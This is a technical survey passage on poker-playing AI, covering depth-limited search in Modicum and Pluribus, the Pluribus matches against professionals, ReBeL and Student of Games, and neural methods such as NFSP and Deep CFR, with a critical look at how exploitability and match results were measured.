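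Brown and colleagues proved that if player 1 has played an equilibrium strategy so far, the values against every non-randomized continuation are enough to find an equilibrium strategy for the subgame. As in re-solving, the program also needs limits on what the opponent can win with each hand at the start of the subgame. Poker has too many continuations to list, so in practice the program offers the opponent a few. The opponent chooses separately at each decision point on the horizon, so ten strategies at each of 100 such points give 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

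The researchers generated these strategies in two ways. In the first, they biased the blueprint by multiplying the probability of one kind of action and rescaling. If the blueprint folds 20% of the time, calls 50% and raises 30%, multiplying the fold probability by ten and rescaling gives a version that folds 71% of the time. In the second, they solved the subgame with the blueprint as the only continuation, computed an approximate best response to the solution, added that response to the list of continuations and repeated the process.

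### Modicum

Brown and colleagues first tested the method in flop hold'em. As in the earlier test of nested solving, they used a bet of 0.75 times the pot, which was missing from the blueprint because it included only bets of 0.5 and 1 times the pot. The program solved from the actual bet to the end of the first round, where it averaged the stored values for the two known bets. After the flop, it used safe solving to the end of the hand.

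With one value per position, the program was more exploitable than with action translation. With more values it was much less exploitable than with translation, and with 16 its exploitability was close to that of a program whose blueprint included the 0.75 bet from the start. Solving to the end of the game would have been slightly better, but that subgame was about 10,000 times larger.

The team then built Modicum, which plays full heads-up no-limit hold'em on a four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory and takes about 20 seconds per hand. Its blueprint took 700 core-hours to compute, compared with about 250,000 for Slumbot's strategy and 2 million for Baby Tartanian8's. Before the flop and on the flop, Modicum searches to the end of the current betting round, where it lets the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the hand. The opponent has ten generated strategies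 before the flop and four on the flop. Those four are the blueprint and versions of it biased towards folding, calling and raising. From the turn on, Modicum solves to the end of the hand.

The table gives Modicum's results in mbb/g, after AIVAT and with 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
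| Search with one value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several values | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

Search improved the blueprint's result by 63 mbb/g against Baby Tartanian8 and 22 against Slumbot, with margins of error of about 14 and 12 if the errors are independent. Against Baby Tartanian8, single-value search produced most of the gain, and using several values added 16 ± 9. Against Slumbot, the extra values added 12 ± 17, which could be chance. Both opponents play from stored tables and do not look for weaknesses, so these matches are a poor test of the flaw that made single-value search worse than translation in flop hold'em.

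One version of Modicum got its second-round values from a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, instead of the usual sampled hands. It lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 11 ± 10, but did far better than the blueprint alone.

Brown and colleagues think Modicum is probably far less exploitable than its two opponents. They base this on the flop hold'em test and did not measure exploitability in the full game. That test used safe solving after the first round, whereas Modicum uses unsafe solving before the flop, on the flop and for its first solve on the turn.

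### Pluribus's blueprint

Pluribus plays with stacks of 100 big blinds. Its developers computed the blueprint by self-play in eight days on one 64-core server, using 12,400 core-hours and less than 512 gigabytes of memory. Brown and Sandholm estimated that this would cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. Libratus's blueprint took nearly 500 times as many core-hours.

Pluribus used Monte Carlo CFR, as Libratus did, but during the first 400 minutes it gave later iterations more weight. After 200 minutes, it skipped, in 95% of iterations, actions with very negative regret, except on the river and when an action ended the hand.

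The resulting blueprint is coarse, with only 200 buckets in each round after the first (Brown and Sandholm, 2019, *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*). Each bucket holds about 6,400 different hands on the flop and 12 million on the river, compared with about 1,900 on the river in Libratus. Brown and Sandholm chose this blueprint size so that a compressed copy would fit in 128 gigabytes of memory during play.

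### How Pluribus searches

In the first betting round, Pluribus normally plays from the blueprint. It searches if an opponent's raise differs by more than one big blind from every size in the blueprint and no more than four players remain. It maps other raises that aren't in the blueprint to sizes that are. From the flop on, it always searches.

1. Pluribus keeps a range for every player, including itself. It updates these by Bayes' rule, assuming that everyone has followed the strategy it computed.
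2. At the start of a round, it builds a subgame from the ranges. If more than two players saw the flop, the flop subgame ends when the turn card comes or after the second raise, whichever is earlier. Turn and river subgames extend to the end of the hand.
3. At the horizon, each remaining player chooses among the blueprint and versions with the probability of folding, calling or raising multiplied by five. The program estimates the outcome by playing out the rest of the hand.
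4. CFR solves the subgame for all the hands that Pluribus might hold. Pluribus then chooses an action for its actual hand.
5. If an opponent makes a bet that the subgame lacks, Pluribus adds the bet and solves again from the start of the round.

The search distinguishes every hand in the current round and groups hands into 500 buckets for each later round. Each solve takes 1 to 33 seconds on two processors with 28 cores in total. Against copies of itself, Pluribus averages 20 seconds per hand.

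In Modicum, only the opponent could choose a continuation strategy. This gave the opponent too much power and made Modicum play too defensively, so in Pluribus the searching player chooses one as well.

Pluribus's search is unsafe because it relies on assumed ranges. Safe methods would not have provided a guarantee either, since their proofs cover only two-player zero-sum games. To reduce the risk, Pluribus always solves from the start of the current betting round, which accounts for the possibility that opponents played the round differently than it first assumed. Brown and Sandholm also argue that unsafe solving usually gives low exploitability when it begins just after new public cards are dealt. But in their earlier experiments in large flop hold'em, unsafe solving made the finest blueprint far more exploitable.

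Pluribus also plays the strategy from CFR's last iteration instead of the average strategy, to avoid bad actions that remain in the average. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that this could make Pluribus more exploitable. They believe the last iteration's strategy is too unpredictable for anyone to exploit in practice, but give no measurement to support this.

### The matches against professionals

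In the main experiment, five professionals at a time played against one copy of Pluribus, for 10,000 hands over 12 days. The 13 participants had each won at least $1 million at poker, and they shared $50,000 according to their results. In a second format, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands as the only human against five copies. Facebook AI (2019), which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon, later added 5,000 hands by Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player at this form of poker.

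| Human players | Hands | Pluribus's advantage (mbb/g) | Standard error | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five professionals, one Pluribus | 10,000 | 48 | 25 | 0.028 |
| Elias | 5,000 | 40 | 22 | 0.033 |
| Ferguson | 5,000 | 25 | 20 | 0.107 |
| Elias and Ferguson combined | 10,000 | 32 | 15 | 0.014 |
| Loeliger | 5,000 | 5 | 10 | not given |

These rates are not comparable with those from heads-up matches. With six players, someone who folds every hand pays 1.5 big blinds every six hands, a loss of 250 mbb/g, compared with 750 mbb/g in heads-up play.

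All the results use AIVAT, which cut the variance about ninefold. In the second format, the researchers also replayed each hand with a copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracted the copy's result. AIVAT requires a player's action probabilities, so it could not correct for the luck of individual humans in the first format. These humans' results ranged from a loss of 493 mbb/g to a win of 230, with standard errors between 86 and 515, so they do not show who played well.

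The statistical evidence for the main result is modest, although Facebook AI described it as a decisive victory. The test was one-tailed, so it tested only for a win by Pluribus. An ordinary two-sided 95% interval around the win rate of 48 runs from about −1 to 97. Facebook AI's announcement gives a p-value of 0.021 instead of 0.028. The difference may come from 13 extra hands played after the planned 10,000. Including them raises the win rate to 50.9, which would give a p-value of about 0.021. The combined result of Elias and Ferguson is stronger, while Loeliger's is compatible with an even contest.

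The second format also has a clearer link to NashConv. With five copies of Pluribus at the table, the human is the only player using a different strategy. A sixth copy would average zero over all the seats, so the human's average winnings are a lower bound on what a best responder could gain by deviating from Pluribus's strategy. All three professionals lost on average, so we learn only that they found no profitable deviation. The main experiment's result can't be interpreted this way because the other five players all used their own strategies.

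### What nobody measured

Brown and Sandholm published no exploitability or NashConv figure for Pluribus, and no test with an automated exploiter such as LBR. They also did not compare Pluribus with its blueprint alone at a six-player table, explaining that measuring the effect of each innovation against humans would have cost too much. They estimate that depth-limited search cut the computation and memory required by at least five orders of magnitude, but this estimate does not measure playing strength. The evidence that depth-limited search improves play therefore comes mainly from Modicum, which plays two-player poker.

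The experiments also did not test Pluribus against colluding opponents. The researchers asked the professionals not to collude and gave them aliases to hide their identities. The copies of Pluribus could not team up deliberately either, because they did not adapt to the other players or know who those players were. Outside researchers cannot easily run the missing tests, because the developers withheld the code to prevent its use in online poker.

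*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen, 2023) studies games that nearly break down into two-player constant-sum games between pairs of players. If near-equilibria of the whole game are also close to equilibria in each of these two-player games, low-regret self-play produces strategies with bounded vulnerability to new opponents. MacQueen demonstrated this in Leduc poker. The result does not give a figure for Pluribus, and it would apply to six-player hold'em only if that game met both conditions.

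Recent papers on agents for larger tables mostly measure agreement with a reference strategy. *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025) evaluates agents in games with three to six players against a hand-built approximation of good play. It estimates the chance of beating several opponents by multiplying the chances of beating each one, as if these were independent. By this method, a hand that beats one opponent 60% of the time would beat five opponents about 8% of the time. An agent can agree closely with this reference and still be easy to exploit, because the reference is not an equilibrium.

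*Teaching AI Agent to Play Poker Strategically Through Preference Optimization* (2026) computes exact exploitability for language models in two small poker games. For six-player hold'em, it measures how often a model's preferred action before the flop matches the action derived from Pluribus's play, so a model that copied Pluribus's mistakes would score better than one that corrected them.

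## ReBeL and Student of Games: search in training and in play

Libratus and Pluribus computed their blueprints without the search they used in play, and DeepStack's networks learned from randomly generated situations. AlphaZero, the chess and Go program, searches before every move of its training games and trains its network on the results. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) introduced ReBeL (Recursive Belief-based Learning), which trains in a similar way for games with hidden information.

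### Public belief states

AlphaZero's network assigns a value to each position, but in poker a position's value also depends on the players' ranges, as in DeepStack. Brown and colleagues therefore make the ranges part of the position. They explain the idea with a simple game in which each player receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise.

Suppose that only a referee sees the cards. On their turn, players announce the probability that they would fold, call or raise with each of the 52 cards, which takes 52 × 3 = 156 numbers. The referee looks at the player's real card and picks an action at random with the announced probabilities. Everyone then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each of the two players holds each card, which takes 2 × 52 = 104 numbers.

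The two games are strategically identical if the players in the ordinary game know each other's strategies. But in the referee's game, both players know the same things, so it is a game of perfect information, like chess. Its positions are public belief states, each consisting of the public situation and both players' ranges. In chess, where nothing is hidden, a public belief state is the position on the board.

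*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example from a poker game with three cards. After the first player checks, the public belief state consists of the word "check" and two distributions over the three cards. Suppose this player always checks with the middle card, two thirds of the time with the lowest and one third of the time with the highest. After a check, the player holds the middle card with probability 1/2, the lowest with probability 1/3 and the highest with probability 1/6. If the player checked with different frequencies, the same action would lead to a different belief state. A network that received only the word "check" would have to give both states the same value.

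One could in theory run AlphaZero's method on the referee's game, but searching directly over its moves is intractable. Each move is a list of continuous probabilities, one for each combination of hand and action. In hold'em, with 1,326 hands and nine actions, the list would have 11,934 entries. ReBeL instead runs CFR on the ordinary form of the game and uses public belief states as inputs to its networks.

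### Why the values of single hands are enough

A public belief state has a unique value V, which is player 1's average winnings if both players follow an equilibrium from there on. CFR needs a separate value for each hand. Brown and colleagues proved that these hand values show how V changes when the ranges change.

The appendix illustrates the proof with a coin that only player 1 sees. It landed heads with probability p, and player 2 has to guess how it landed. Suppose player 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong. Player 1 then averages 1 − 2p if player 2 guesses heads and 2p − 1 if player 2 guesses tails. Player 2 chooses the guess that is worse for player 1, so

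V(p) = min(1 − 2p, 2p − 1).

If p = 0.8, player 2 guesses heads. Heads is then worth −1 to player 1 and tails is worth 1, so V = 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6. Moving 0.01 of probability from heads to tails raises V by 0.01 times the difference between the two hand values, or 0.02. Calculating V directly at p = 0.79 gives the same result, −0.58.

In general, the theorem says that the value of hand s in belief state β is

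v(s | β) = V(β) + g · ŝ,

where ŝ is the direction in which hand s becomes more likely and g is a supergradient of V. A supergradient is the slope of a straight line or plane that touches V from above. V can have kinks, where several slopes are valid. At p = 0.5, for example, both guesses are equally good for player 2, and heads may be worth anything from −1 to 1 depending on how player 2 chooses between them. An average of valid slopes is also valid, so the network can learn from solutions that picked different equilibria.

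The theorem implies that a solver could in principle work with a network that predicts only V. Brown and colleagues suggest that this might help in games with billions of private situations. ReBeL's network instead predicts the hand values directly.

### The self-play loop

ReBeL starts with an untrained value network and plays hands against itself. Each hand follows the same steps.

1. Starting from the current public belief state, the program builds a subgame that extends a limited distance ahead. In poker, it ends with the current betting round.
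2. It solves this subgame with CFR. On every iteration, it works out the belief state at each leaf of the subgame and gets the values of the hands there from the network.
3. It averages the hand values at the root over all iterations and stores them with the root's belief state as a training example.
4. It picks a random iteration of the solver and follows that iteration's strategy to a leaf. One of the two players chooses actions at random 25% of the time, so that training also covers unusual situations.
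5. The leaf becomes the new root, and the program repeats the process until the hand ends.

The last subgame of a hand ends in real payoffs, so its solutions do not depend on the network. As the network learns these values, the solutions for earlier rounds improve. The program picks a random iteration in step 4 because the solver queries the network on every iteration, including early ones with poor strategies. Brown and colleagues proved that, with an idealized network that stores every value exactly, the error for any belief state that can occur in play falls to at most C/√T, where T is the number of CFR iterations and C is a constant of the game.

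The ReBeL paper compares training on random situations to learning Go by placing stones on the board at random. DeepStack made random training workable by grouping hands and generating more realistic ranges than uniform sampling would. ReBeL does not group hands, and the main poker knowledge it uses is a list of at most nine actions per decision. It uses a single value network for all rounds, whose input includes 2,652 probabilities, one for each of the 1,326 hands each player could hold. Generating the training data for the full game used 720 graphics processors.

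ReBeL also trains a policy network on the solver's strategies. In play, this network supplies a starting strategy for CFR, which then continues as if it had already run 15 iterations.

The poker agent uses a modified solver called CFR-AVG. Ordinary depth-limited CFR computes the belief states at the leaves from the current iteration's strategy, which may keep fluctuating. CFR-AVG computes them from the average strategy, so the network has to handle a narrower range of inputs. Brown and colleagues proved that one form of CFR-AVG converges, but they used a faster form for which they gave no proof. The CFR-AVG agent beat Baby Tartanian8 by 9 ± 4 mbb/g, while an agent trained in the same way with ordinary depth-limited CFR lost to it by 10 ± 3 mbb/g.

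### Safe play without an opt-out

In training, ReBeL has access to both players' strategies, so it can compute the exact belief state. In play, it doesn't have access to a real opponent's strategy and has to assume a range for them. Using the range from its own solution, though the obvious choice, is unsafe solving.

In a version of rock-paper-scissors where scissors doubles the stakes, the equilibrium is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. If ReBeL moves second and its solver estimates that player 1 chooses rock 40.01% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 19.99%, the best reply to exactly this strategy is to choose paper every time. An opponent who knows how the program works can then choose scissors and win 2 points every game.

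DeepStack prevents this by letting the opponent opt out for a stored value. ReBeL instead stops the solver at a random iteration and assumes both players are following that iteration's strategy. The opponent may know the algorithm but cannot see which iteration it picked. Player 1's strategy contains slightly too much rock on some iterations and slightly too much paper or scissors on others, so ReBeL's replies vary. Over all iterations, these replies average close to 40/40/20. If they did not, one of player 1's actions would do better than the rest, and CFR would shift player 1's strategy towards it. ReBeL can therefore choose paper with certainty in a single game, as long as it does so in about 40% of games.

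The random choice could land on an early iteration with a very poor strategy. ReBeL's version of CFR reduces this risk by making the probability of choosing an iteration proportional to its number, so there is only about a 1% chance of choosing one from the first tenth.

If the value network's error is at most δ, the method plays an equilibrium strategy in expectation to within

C₁ × δ + C₂ / √T,

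where C₁ and C₂ are constants of the game. (The printed theorem multiplies the second term by δ as well, but then a perfect network would give perfect play after a single iteration. The proof leads to the form above.) As with DeepStack, more iterations cannot remove the part of the bound that comes from the network's errors. The theorem also doesn't fully cover the poker agent, which uses the unproven form of CFR-AVG and considers only a few bet sizes.

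Brown and colleagues prefer this approach partly because opt-out methods can lead the search to belief states that never occurred in training, where the network may be inaccurate. They also argue that the constraints of earlier safe methods hurt performance in practice.

### Exploitability in two smaller games

Brown and colleagues computed exact best responses in small versions of Liar's Dice. Each player secretly rolls one or more dice. The players take turns making higher and higher claims about how many dice show a certain face, until one challenges the last claim. A die showing the highest face counts towards every claim.

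ReBeL looked two actions ahead and ran 1,024 iterations in each subgame. The baseline ran the same number of iterations on the whole game without a network. Both were also tested with fictitious play, a simpler algorithm in which each player repeatedly computes a best response to the opponent's average strategy.

| Exploitability per game | 1 die, 5 faces | 1 die, 6 faces | 2 dice, 3 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
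| CFR on the whole game | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Fictitious play on the whole game | 0.024 | 0.039 | 0.057 |
| ReBeL with CFR | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| ReBeL with fictitious play | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.020 |

ReBeL's strategy depends on a randomly chosen iteration, so the researchers averaged the strategies from 1,024 runs before computing the best response. A finite sample leaves some random error that a best responder can exploit, so ReBeL's exploitability figures are upper bounds. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, ReBeL with CFR is exploitable for about 2% of the stake. Solving the whole game with CFR gave 8 to 15 times lower exploitability, but this is only possible for small enough games.

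The second test used turn endgame hold'em, in which both players check or call until the third betting round. The game has about 2 × 10¹¹ decision points even with fixed stacks and bet sizes. ReBeL trained on all combinations of public cards, but the researchers measured its exploitability on only one set of four public cards, with 20,000 chips per player. In that case, ReBeL was about as exploitable as a strategy from 125 iterations of CFR on the whole game. According to Brown and colleagues, top poker agents typically use 100 to 1,000 iterations.

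They also trained a network on random belief states for this game, and it failed to learn anything useful, which shows that the choice of training situations is crucial. However, the random ranges were uniform and the network did not group hands, so the result does not apply directly to DeepStack's training method.

These tests do not show how much search during play reduced exploitability, because every ReBeL agent tested used it. In poker, the policy network could have chosen actions by itself, but the tests compare only searches that use different value networks, with or without a starting strategy from the policy network.

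### Matches and local best response

In full no-limit hold'em, ReBeL played against LBR, two competition programs, and Dong Kim, the professional who had lost the least to Libratus. The results are in mbb/g with one standard error.

| Opponent | ReBeL's result | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Slumbot | 45 ± 5 | win rate |
| Baby Tartanian8 | 9 ± 4 | win rate |
| Dong Kim | 165 ± 69 | win rate |
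| LBR | 881 ± 94 | a lower bound on exploitability, but only the trivial bound of zero |

LBR had to call in the first two betting rounds and could then fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in. With these actions, it had won 4,020 mbb/g from Slumbot 2016 and lost 383 mbb/g to DeepStack. It lost more to ReBeL, which therefore avoided the weaknesses that LBR exploits in older programs. As with Supremus, the larger loss does not show that ReBeL is less exploitable than DeepStack.

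Kim played 7,500 hands from home, sometimes as many as four games at once. Without AIVAT, which reduces the effect of luck, his measured loss was 358 ± 188 mbb/g. He earned $1 per hand, plus or minus 5 cents for each big blind won or lost per 100 hands, with a minimum of 75 cents. He reached this minimum at a loss of 50 mbb/g, so larger losses did not reduce his pay further. However, he did not know his exact score during the match, so he may still have had a reason to try.

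The result is statistically significant, but its 95% interval is wide, from about 30 to 300 mbb/g. Kim had lost 29 mbb/g to Libratus, with an estimated standard error of 78. The two results differ by 136 mbb/g, with a standard error of about 104, so we cannot conclude that ReBeL is the stronger agent. Libratus had also beaten Baby Tartanian8 by 63 mbb/g, compared with ReBeL's 9. ReBeL needed much less computation to play, averaging less than two seconds per hand in self-play, while Libratus used 50 supercomputer nodes per game.

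### Student of Games

*Student of Games* describes an algorithm of the same name, first called Player of Games, that learned chess, Go, no-limit hold'em and Scotland Yard, a game in which detectives chase a fugitive whose location they see only in certain rounds. Like ReBeL, Student of Games trains through self-play with search, and its network takes public belief states as input. But ReBeL's guarantee requires the same search algorithm in training and in play. Student of Games instead uses safe re-solving with an opt-out, as DeepStack does, so it can search more in play than it did in training.

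ReBeL's subgames have a fixed depth, which doesn't suit chess or Go, where a program needs to look far ahead along a few promising lines. Student of Games starts with a small tree and alternates between solving it and enlarging it.

1. The program runs CFR on the current tree, with the network supplying the values at its edge.
2. It samples a private situation from the ranges and simulates play down the tree. Half the time, it picks actions by CFR's average strategy. The other half, it favours actions that have high values or that the network recommends, as AlphaZero does.
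3. When the simulation leaves the tree, the program adds the new public situation. In games with hidden information, it adds every possible action there, because the best strategy may mix several of them. In chess and Go, it adds only one.

The searches also provide the training data. During a search, the program records some of the belief states for which it queried the network. A separate process solves each of these states with a new search and trains the network on the resulting values.

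The paper proves that after D re-solves, exploitability is at most

(5D + 2) × (F × ε + N × U × √(A / T)),

where ε is the error of the value network, F the number of situations at the edge of the tree and T the number of iterations in each search. N counts the private situations inside the tree, U is the largest possible difference in value between two strategies, and A is the largest number of actions at any decision. The factor in front is 2 without re-solving and 27 after five re-solves.

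The proof also defines the network's error more sensibly than DeepStack's theorem did. In matching pennies, suppose player 1 wins if the two coins match and chooses heads with probability 0.501. Player 2's only perfect reply is tails, which makes heads worth −1 to player 1 and tails worth 1. A network that values both at 0 has an error of 2 by DeepStack's definition, the sum of the two differences. But player 2 could toss a fair coin and do only 0.002 worse, and both values would then be 0. Under the new definition, values count as accurate if they belong to such a nearly perfect strategy. This change matters for training because the exact values jump when the probability of heads passes 0.5, and such jumps are hard for networks to learn.

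Student of Games reports exploitability in Leduc hold'em and on a small Scotland Yard map. The researchers ran the search at every public situation, each time building on the earlier searches, and combined the results into a full strategy. They repeated this with 50 random seeds. Exploitability fell with more training, and it also fell with more search simulations for the same network. The second result is evidence that search in play matters, although every version searched to some extent.

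Searching more does not help as much with an unsuitable algorithm. The paper also tests Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search, which samples possible hidden cards and simulates play without the safeguards of re-solving. Its best strategy in Leduc, with 10,000 simulations per decision, was still exploitable for 465 thousandths of a chip per hand. The best policy that the researchers trained with A2C reached 78 without any search. (Timbers and colleagues had measured about 2,390 for their A2C agent, so results for this method vary greatly between training runs.)

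In no-limit hold'em, Student of Games beat the 2019 version of Slumbot by 7 ± 3 mbb/g over 3.1 million hands. The paper reports the 3 as a 95% interval in one place and a standard error in another, but the win is statistically significant either way. The margin is much smaller than ReBeL's 45 or Supremus's 176, possibly because Student of Games considered only one bet size in each hand, drawn at random between half the pot and the full pot. LBR, which could only fold or call, lost to Student of Games by 434 ± 9 mbb/g. DeepStack beat LBR by 428 ± 87 in the same setting, but ReBeL's 881 comes from a different setting.

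Student of Games won 55% of its Scotland Yard matches against the best existing program, using 400 simulations per move against the program's 10 million. It was weaker than AlphaZero in chess and much weaker in Go. The researchers suggest that CFR is less efficient than AlphaZero's tree search in games without hidden information.

### Later agents that search

*RL-CFR* (2024) builds on a reimplementation of ReBeL and trains another network to choose which bet sizes the search considers. Both agents used value networks trained with the standard bet sizes, so any difference between them should come from the choice of bet sizes. The new agent beat the reimplementation by 64 ± 11 mbb/g over 600,000 hands. Against Slumbot, the new agent won 84 ± 17 mbb/g and the reimplementation won 18 ± 16. The paper also reports exploitabilities of 17 mbb/g for the new agent and 20 for the reimplementation,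 though these cannot be exact figures for full no-limit hold'em. Choosing better bet sizes clearly raised the win rate, but there is little evidence that it made the agent much harder to exploit.

ReBeL also serves as a baseline for other methods. *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of bluffing games for testing learning algorithms, runs ReBeL with two CFR iterations per subgame and a value network with two hidden layers of 128 units. ReBeL used 1,024 iterations in its original Liar's Dice tests, so a comparison at such small settings is a poor test of its search.

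ReBeL and Student of Games need a list of every private situation that fits the public information. That list would be far too long in games such as Stratego, where players hide the identities of their pieces. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) proposes learning a simplified model of the game and searching in that model. In small games, when the model had enough capacity, the search produced less exploitable strategies than a policy trained alongside the model with Regularized Nash Dynamics, a method that needs no search. The work covers only games without chance events, which excludes poker.

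Other researchers train a policy without search and add search only during play. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (2023) takes this approach, and *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) applies it on a larger scale with Ataraxos, a Stratego agent. Ataraxos's policy learns from self-play, and a second network then learns to generate likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces. During a game, the search samples arrangements from this network instead of listing every possible one. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls Ataraxos's play "vastly superhuman", but this describes its strength in matches, not its exploitability.

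## Neural policies that play without search

A policy network takes a player's cards and the betting so far and returns a probability for each action. An agent that plays directly from these probabilities has a fixed strategy, like Cepheus, but needs far less memory than a table. Moravčík and colleagues reported that the table for Full Cards took up almost two terabytes. Deep CFR, described below, used a network with 98,948 parameters for a game with over a billion decision points. A policy network's mistakes come from training, or from a network too small to represent a good strategy, rather than from card buckets.

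### Neural fictitious self-play

ReBeL's tests included fictitious play, a simpler alternative to CFR in which each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the opponent's average play so far. If the opponent has chosen rock three times and scissors once, the best response is paper. Each response is easy to exploit on its own, but in two-player zero-sum games the average of the responses approaches equilibrium.

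Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, replaced both the best response and the average strategy with neural networks. In their method, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), two agents learn by playing each other.

1. At the start of a hand, each agent chooses its best-response network with probability 10% and its average network otherwise. The chosen network plays the whole hand.
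2. The agent stores what happened in one memory. If the best-response network was playing, it also stores its own actions in a second memory.
3. The best-response network learns from the first memory to predict the value of each action.
4. The average network learns from the second memory to imitate past best responses.

The 10% is a compromise, because an agent that always played its average strategy would face the right opponent but never produce new best responses to imitate. In Leduc hold'em, raising the share to 50% stalled progress. The second memory keeps a random sample of everything the agent has ever stored there, so early and late responses count equally. When Heinrich and Silver kept only recent actions, training diverged.

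NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06 chips per hand in Leduc, although the paper's definition doesn't make clear whether this is NashConv or half of it. Tabular fictitious play typically needs about 1,000 iterations to reach that level. DQN, a standard method that learns action values and plays the action with the highest estimated value, remained highly exploitable, as did its average strategy over time.

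Larger networks were less exploitable, so network size explains some of the remaining exploitability. Training errors also matter. When Heinrich and Silver added random errors to the best responses in the tabular version, more noise led to higher exploitability, but exploitability still fell over time at every noise level.

In limit hold'em, NFSP played against the top three programs from the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition. It always took the action that its average-policy network gave the highest probability.

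| Opponent | NFSP's result (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| escabeche | −52.1 ± 8.5 |
| SmooCT | −17.4 ± 9.0 |
| Hyperborean | −13.6 ± 9.2 |

Heinrich and Silver call this competitive with superhuman programs, which is a fair description of match strength. But match strength indicates little about exploitability, as the older programs' narrow losses to Cepheus showed. Removing the randomness from NFSP's play also improved its result against SmooCT from about −50 to about −20, even though doing so makes a strategy more predictable.

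The paper gives no exploitability for limit hold'em. The 2011 best-response method could in principle compute it, since the policy is fixed, but would have to run the network at every decision point. At a million evaluations per second, the 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points would take ten years. Converting equivalent suits to a standard form before each evaluation would cut this to about 160 days.

### Deep CFR

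In *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2018) replaced CFR's table of regrets with a neural network.

1. The program samples a fixed number of partial passes through the game, as Libratus's Monte Carlo CFR does.
2. At each decision point, it gets the current strategy by regret matching on the outputs of the value network.
3. It estimates how much better or worse each action would have done than the current strategy, and stores the estimates in a memory.
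4. It trains a new value network from scratch on samples from all iterations so far.

The network learns the average of the sampled regrets at a decision point, whereas CFR uses their sum. Regret matching gives the same probabilities either way because it depends only on the regrets' proportions. If two actions have total regrets of 30 and 10 after 100 visits, their averages are 0.3 and 0.1, and both pairs give probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4.

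Because CFR's guarantee applies to the average strategy, the program also stores the strategies it uses across iterations. After the last iteration, it trains a second network to predict their average, and this network is the agent that plays.

With enough memory, as the number of iterations grows, a player's average regret is with high probability at most

4 × |I| × √(|A| × Δ × ε),

where |I| is the player's number of decision points, |A| the largest number of actions, Δ the range of payoffs and ε the amount by which the value network's error exceeds the lowest achievable error. Cutting that excess to a quarter halves the bound. More iterations do not help once the network's error dominates. The bound is far too loose to supply a useful figure for poker, since |I| runs to hundreds of millions even in the small game below, and the second network's imitation error comes on top.

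Brown and colleagues' main test of Deep CFR used flop hold'em with fixed bet sizes, so its results are not comparable with those for the no-limit flop hold'em in Brown and Sandholm's experiments. Brown and colleagues measured total exploitability (NashConv). They report that Deep CFR outperformed NFSP and was competitive with the best card abstractions designed for poker. They also tested relative performance in full limit hold'em.

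### Later versions of Deep CFR

*Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) removes Deep CFR's second network. The agent keeps the value networks from all iterations, picks one at random before each hand and follows its strategy throughout. This reproduces CFR's average strategy, including the weighting by the player's own probability of reaching each point, without training a network to approximate it. Steinberger reports lower exploitability than Deep CFR and better results in direct matches. Some of Deep CFR's exploitability therefore came from imitating the average strategy, a training flaw unrelated to search.

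*D2CFR* (2021) partly confirms this in Leduc, where Steinberger's version was less exploitable than Deep CFR after roughly the first 170 iterations. D2CFR reached lower exploitability than both, which the paper attributes to a different value network design and an extra module that corrects inaccurate estimates early in training.

Deep CFR needs a simulator that can return to a decision and try each action. Other versions learn only from complete hands, trying one action at each decision. To correct for the untried actions, the program divides each result by the probability of having sampled it. An action sampled 1% of the time has its result multiplied by 100, so the estimates vary widely. DREAM reduces this variation by subtracting a learned prediction of the result, while ESCHER avoids the division by using a fixed sampling strategy and a learned value for each situation.

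*Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to faster variants of CFR. Deep CFR's memory cannot reproduce CFR+, because CFR+ resets negative totals to zero, which makes the result depend on the order of the regrets. A regret of −5 followed by +3 leaves a total of 3, but +3 followed by −5 leaves 0, even though the average over stored samples is the same in both cases.

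Their program instead trains each new network on the output of the last one. In iteration t, the target for an action is

max(R, 0) × (t − 1)^α / ((t − 1)^α + 1) + r,

where R is the previous network's total for the action, r is the new estimate and α controls how fast old results fade. With α = 1.5, a total of 9 after four iterations counts as 8 in the fifth.

The program also leaves out the opponent's probability of reaching the decision point, which ordinary counterfactual regrets include. This probability may be tiny in a long hand, and networks are poor at learning numbers that differ by orders of magnitude. Xu and colleagues report faster convergence than other methods that learn from complete hands, and better match results in a large poker game. Match results measure playing strength, not exploitability.

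### Policy gradients and regularization

Policy-gradient methods are simpler. The agent plays against itself and adjusts its network to increase the probability of actions that did better than expected. In games with hidden information, the players' strategies can cycle without converging. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if one player starts to play rock more often, the other learns to play paper, and the first then learns to play scissors. For years, researchers therefore considered these methods unsuitable for such games.

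Regularization can stop the circling by penalizing a strategy for moving away from a reference strategy. Magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2023, chooses the new strategy π to maximize

Σ π(a) × q(a) − α × KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) × KL(π, π_old),

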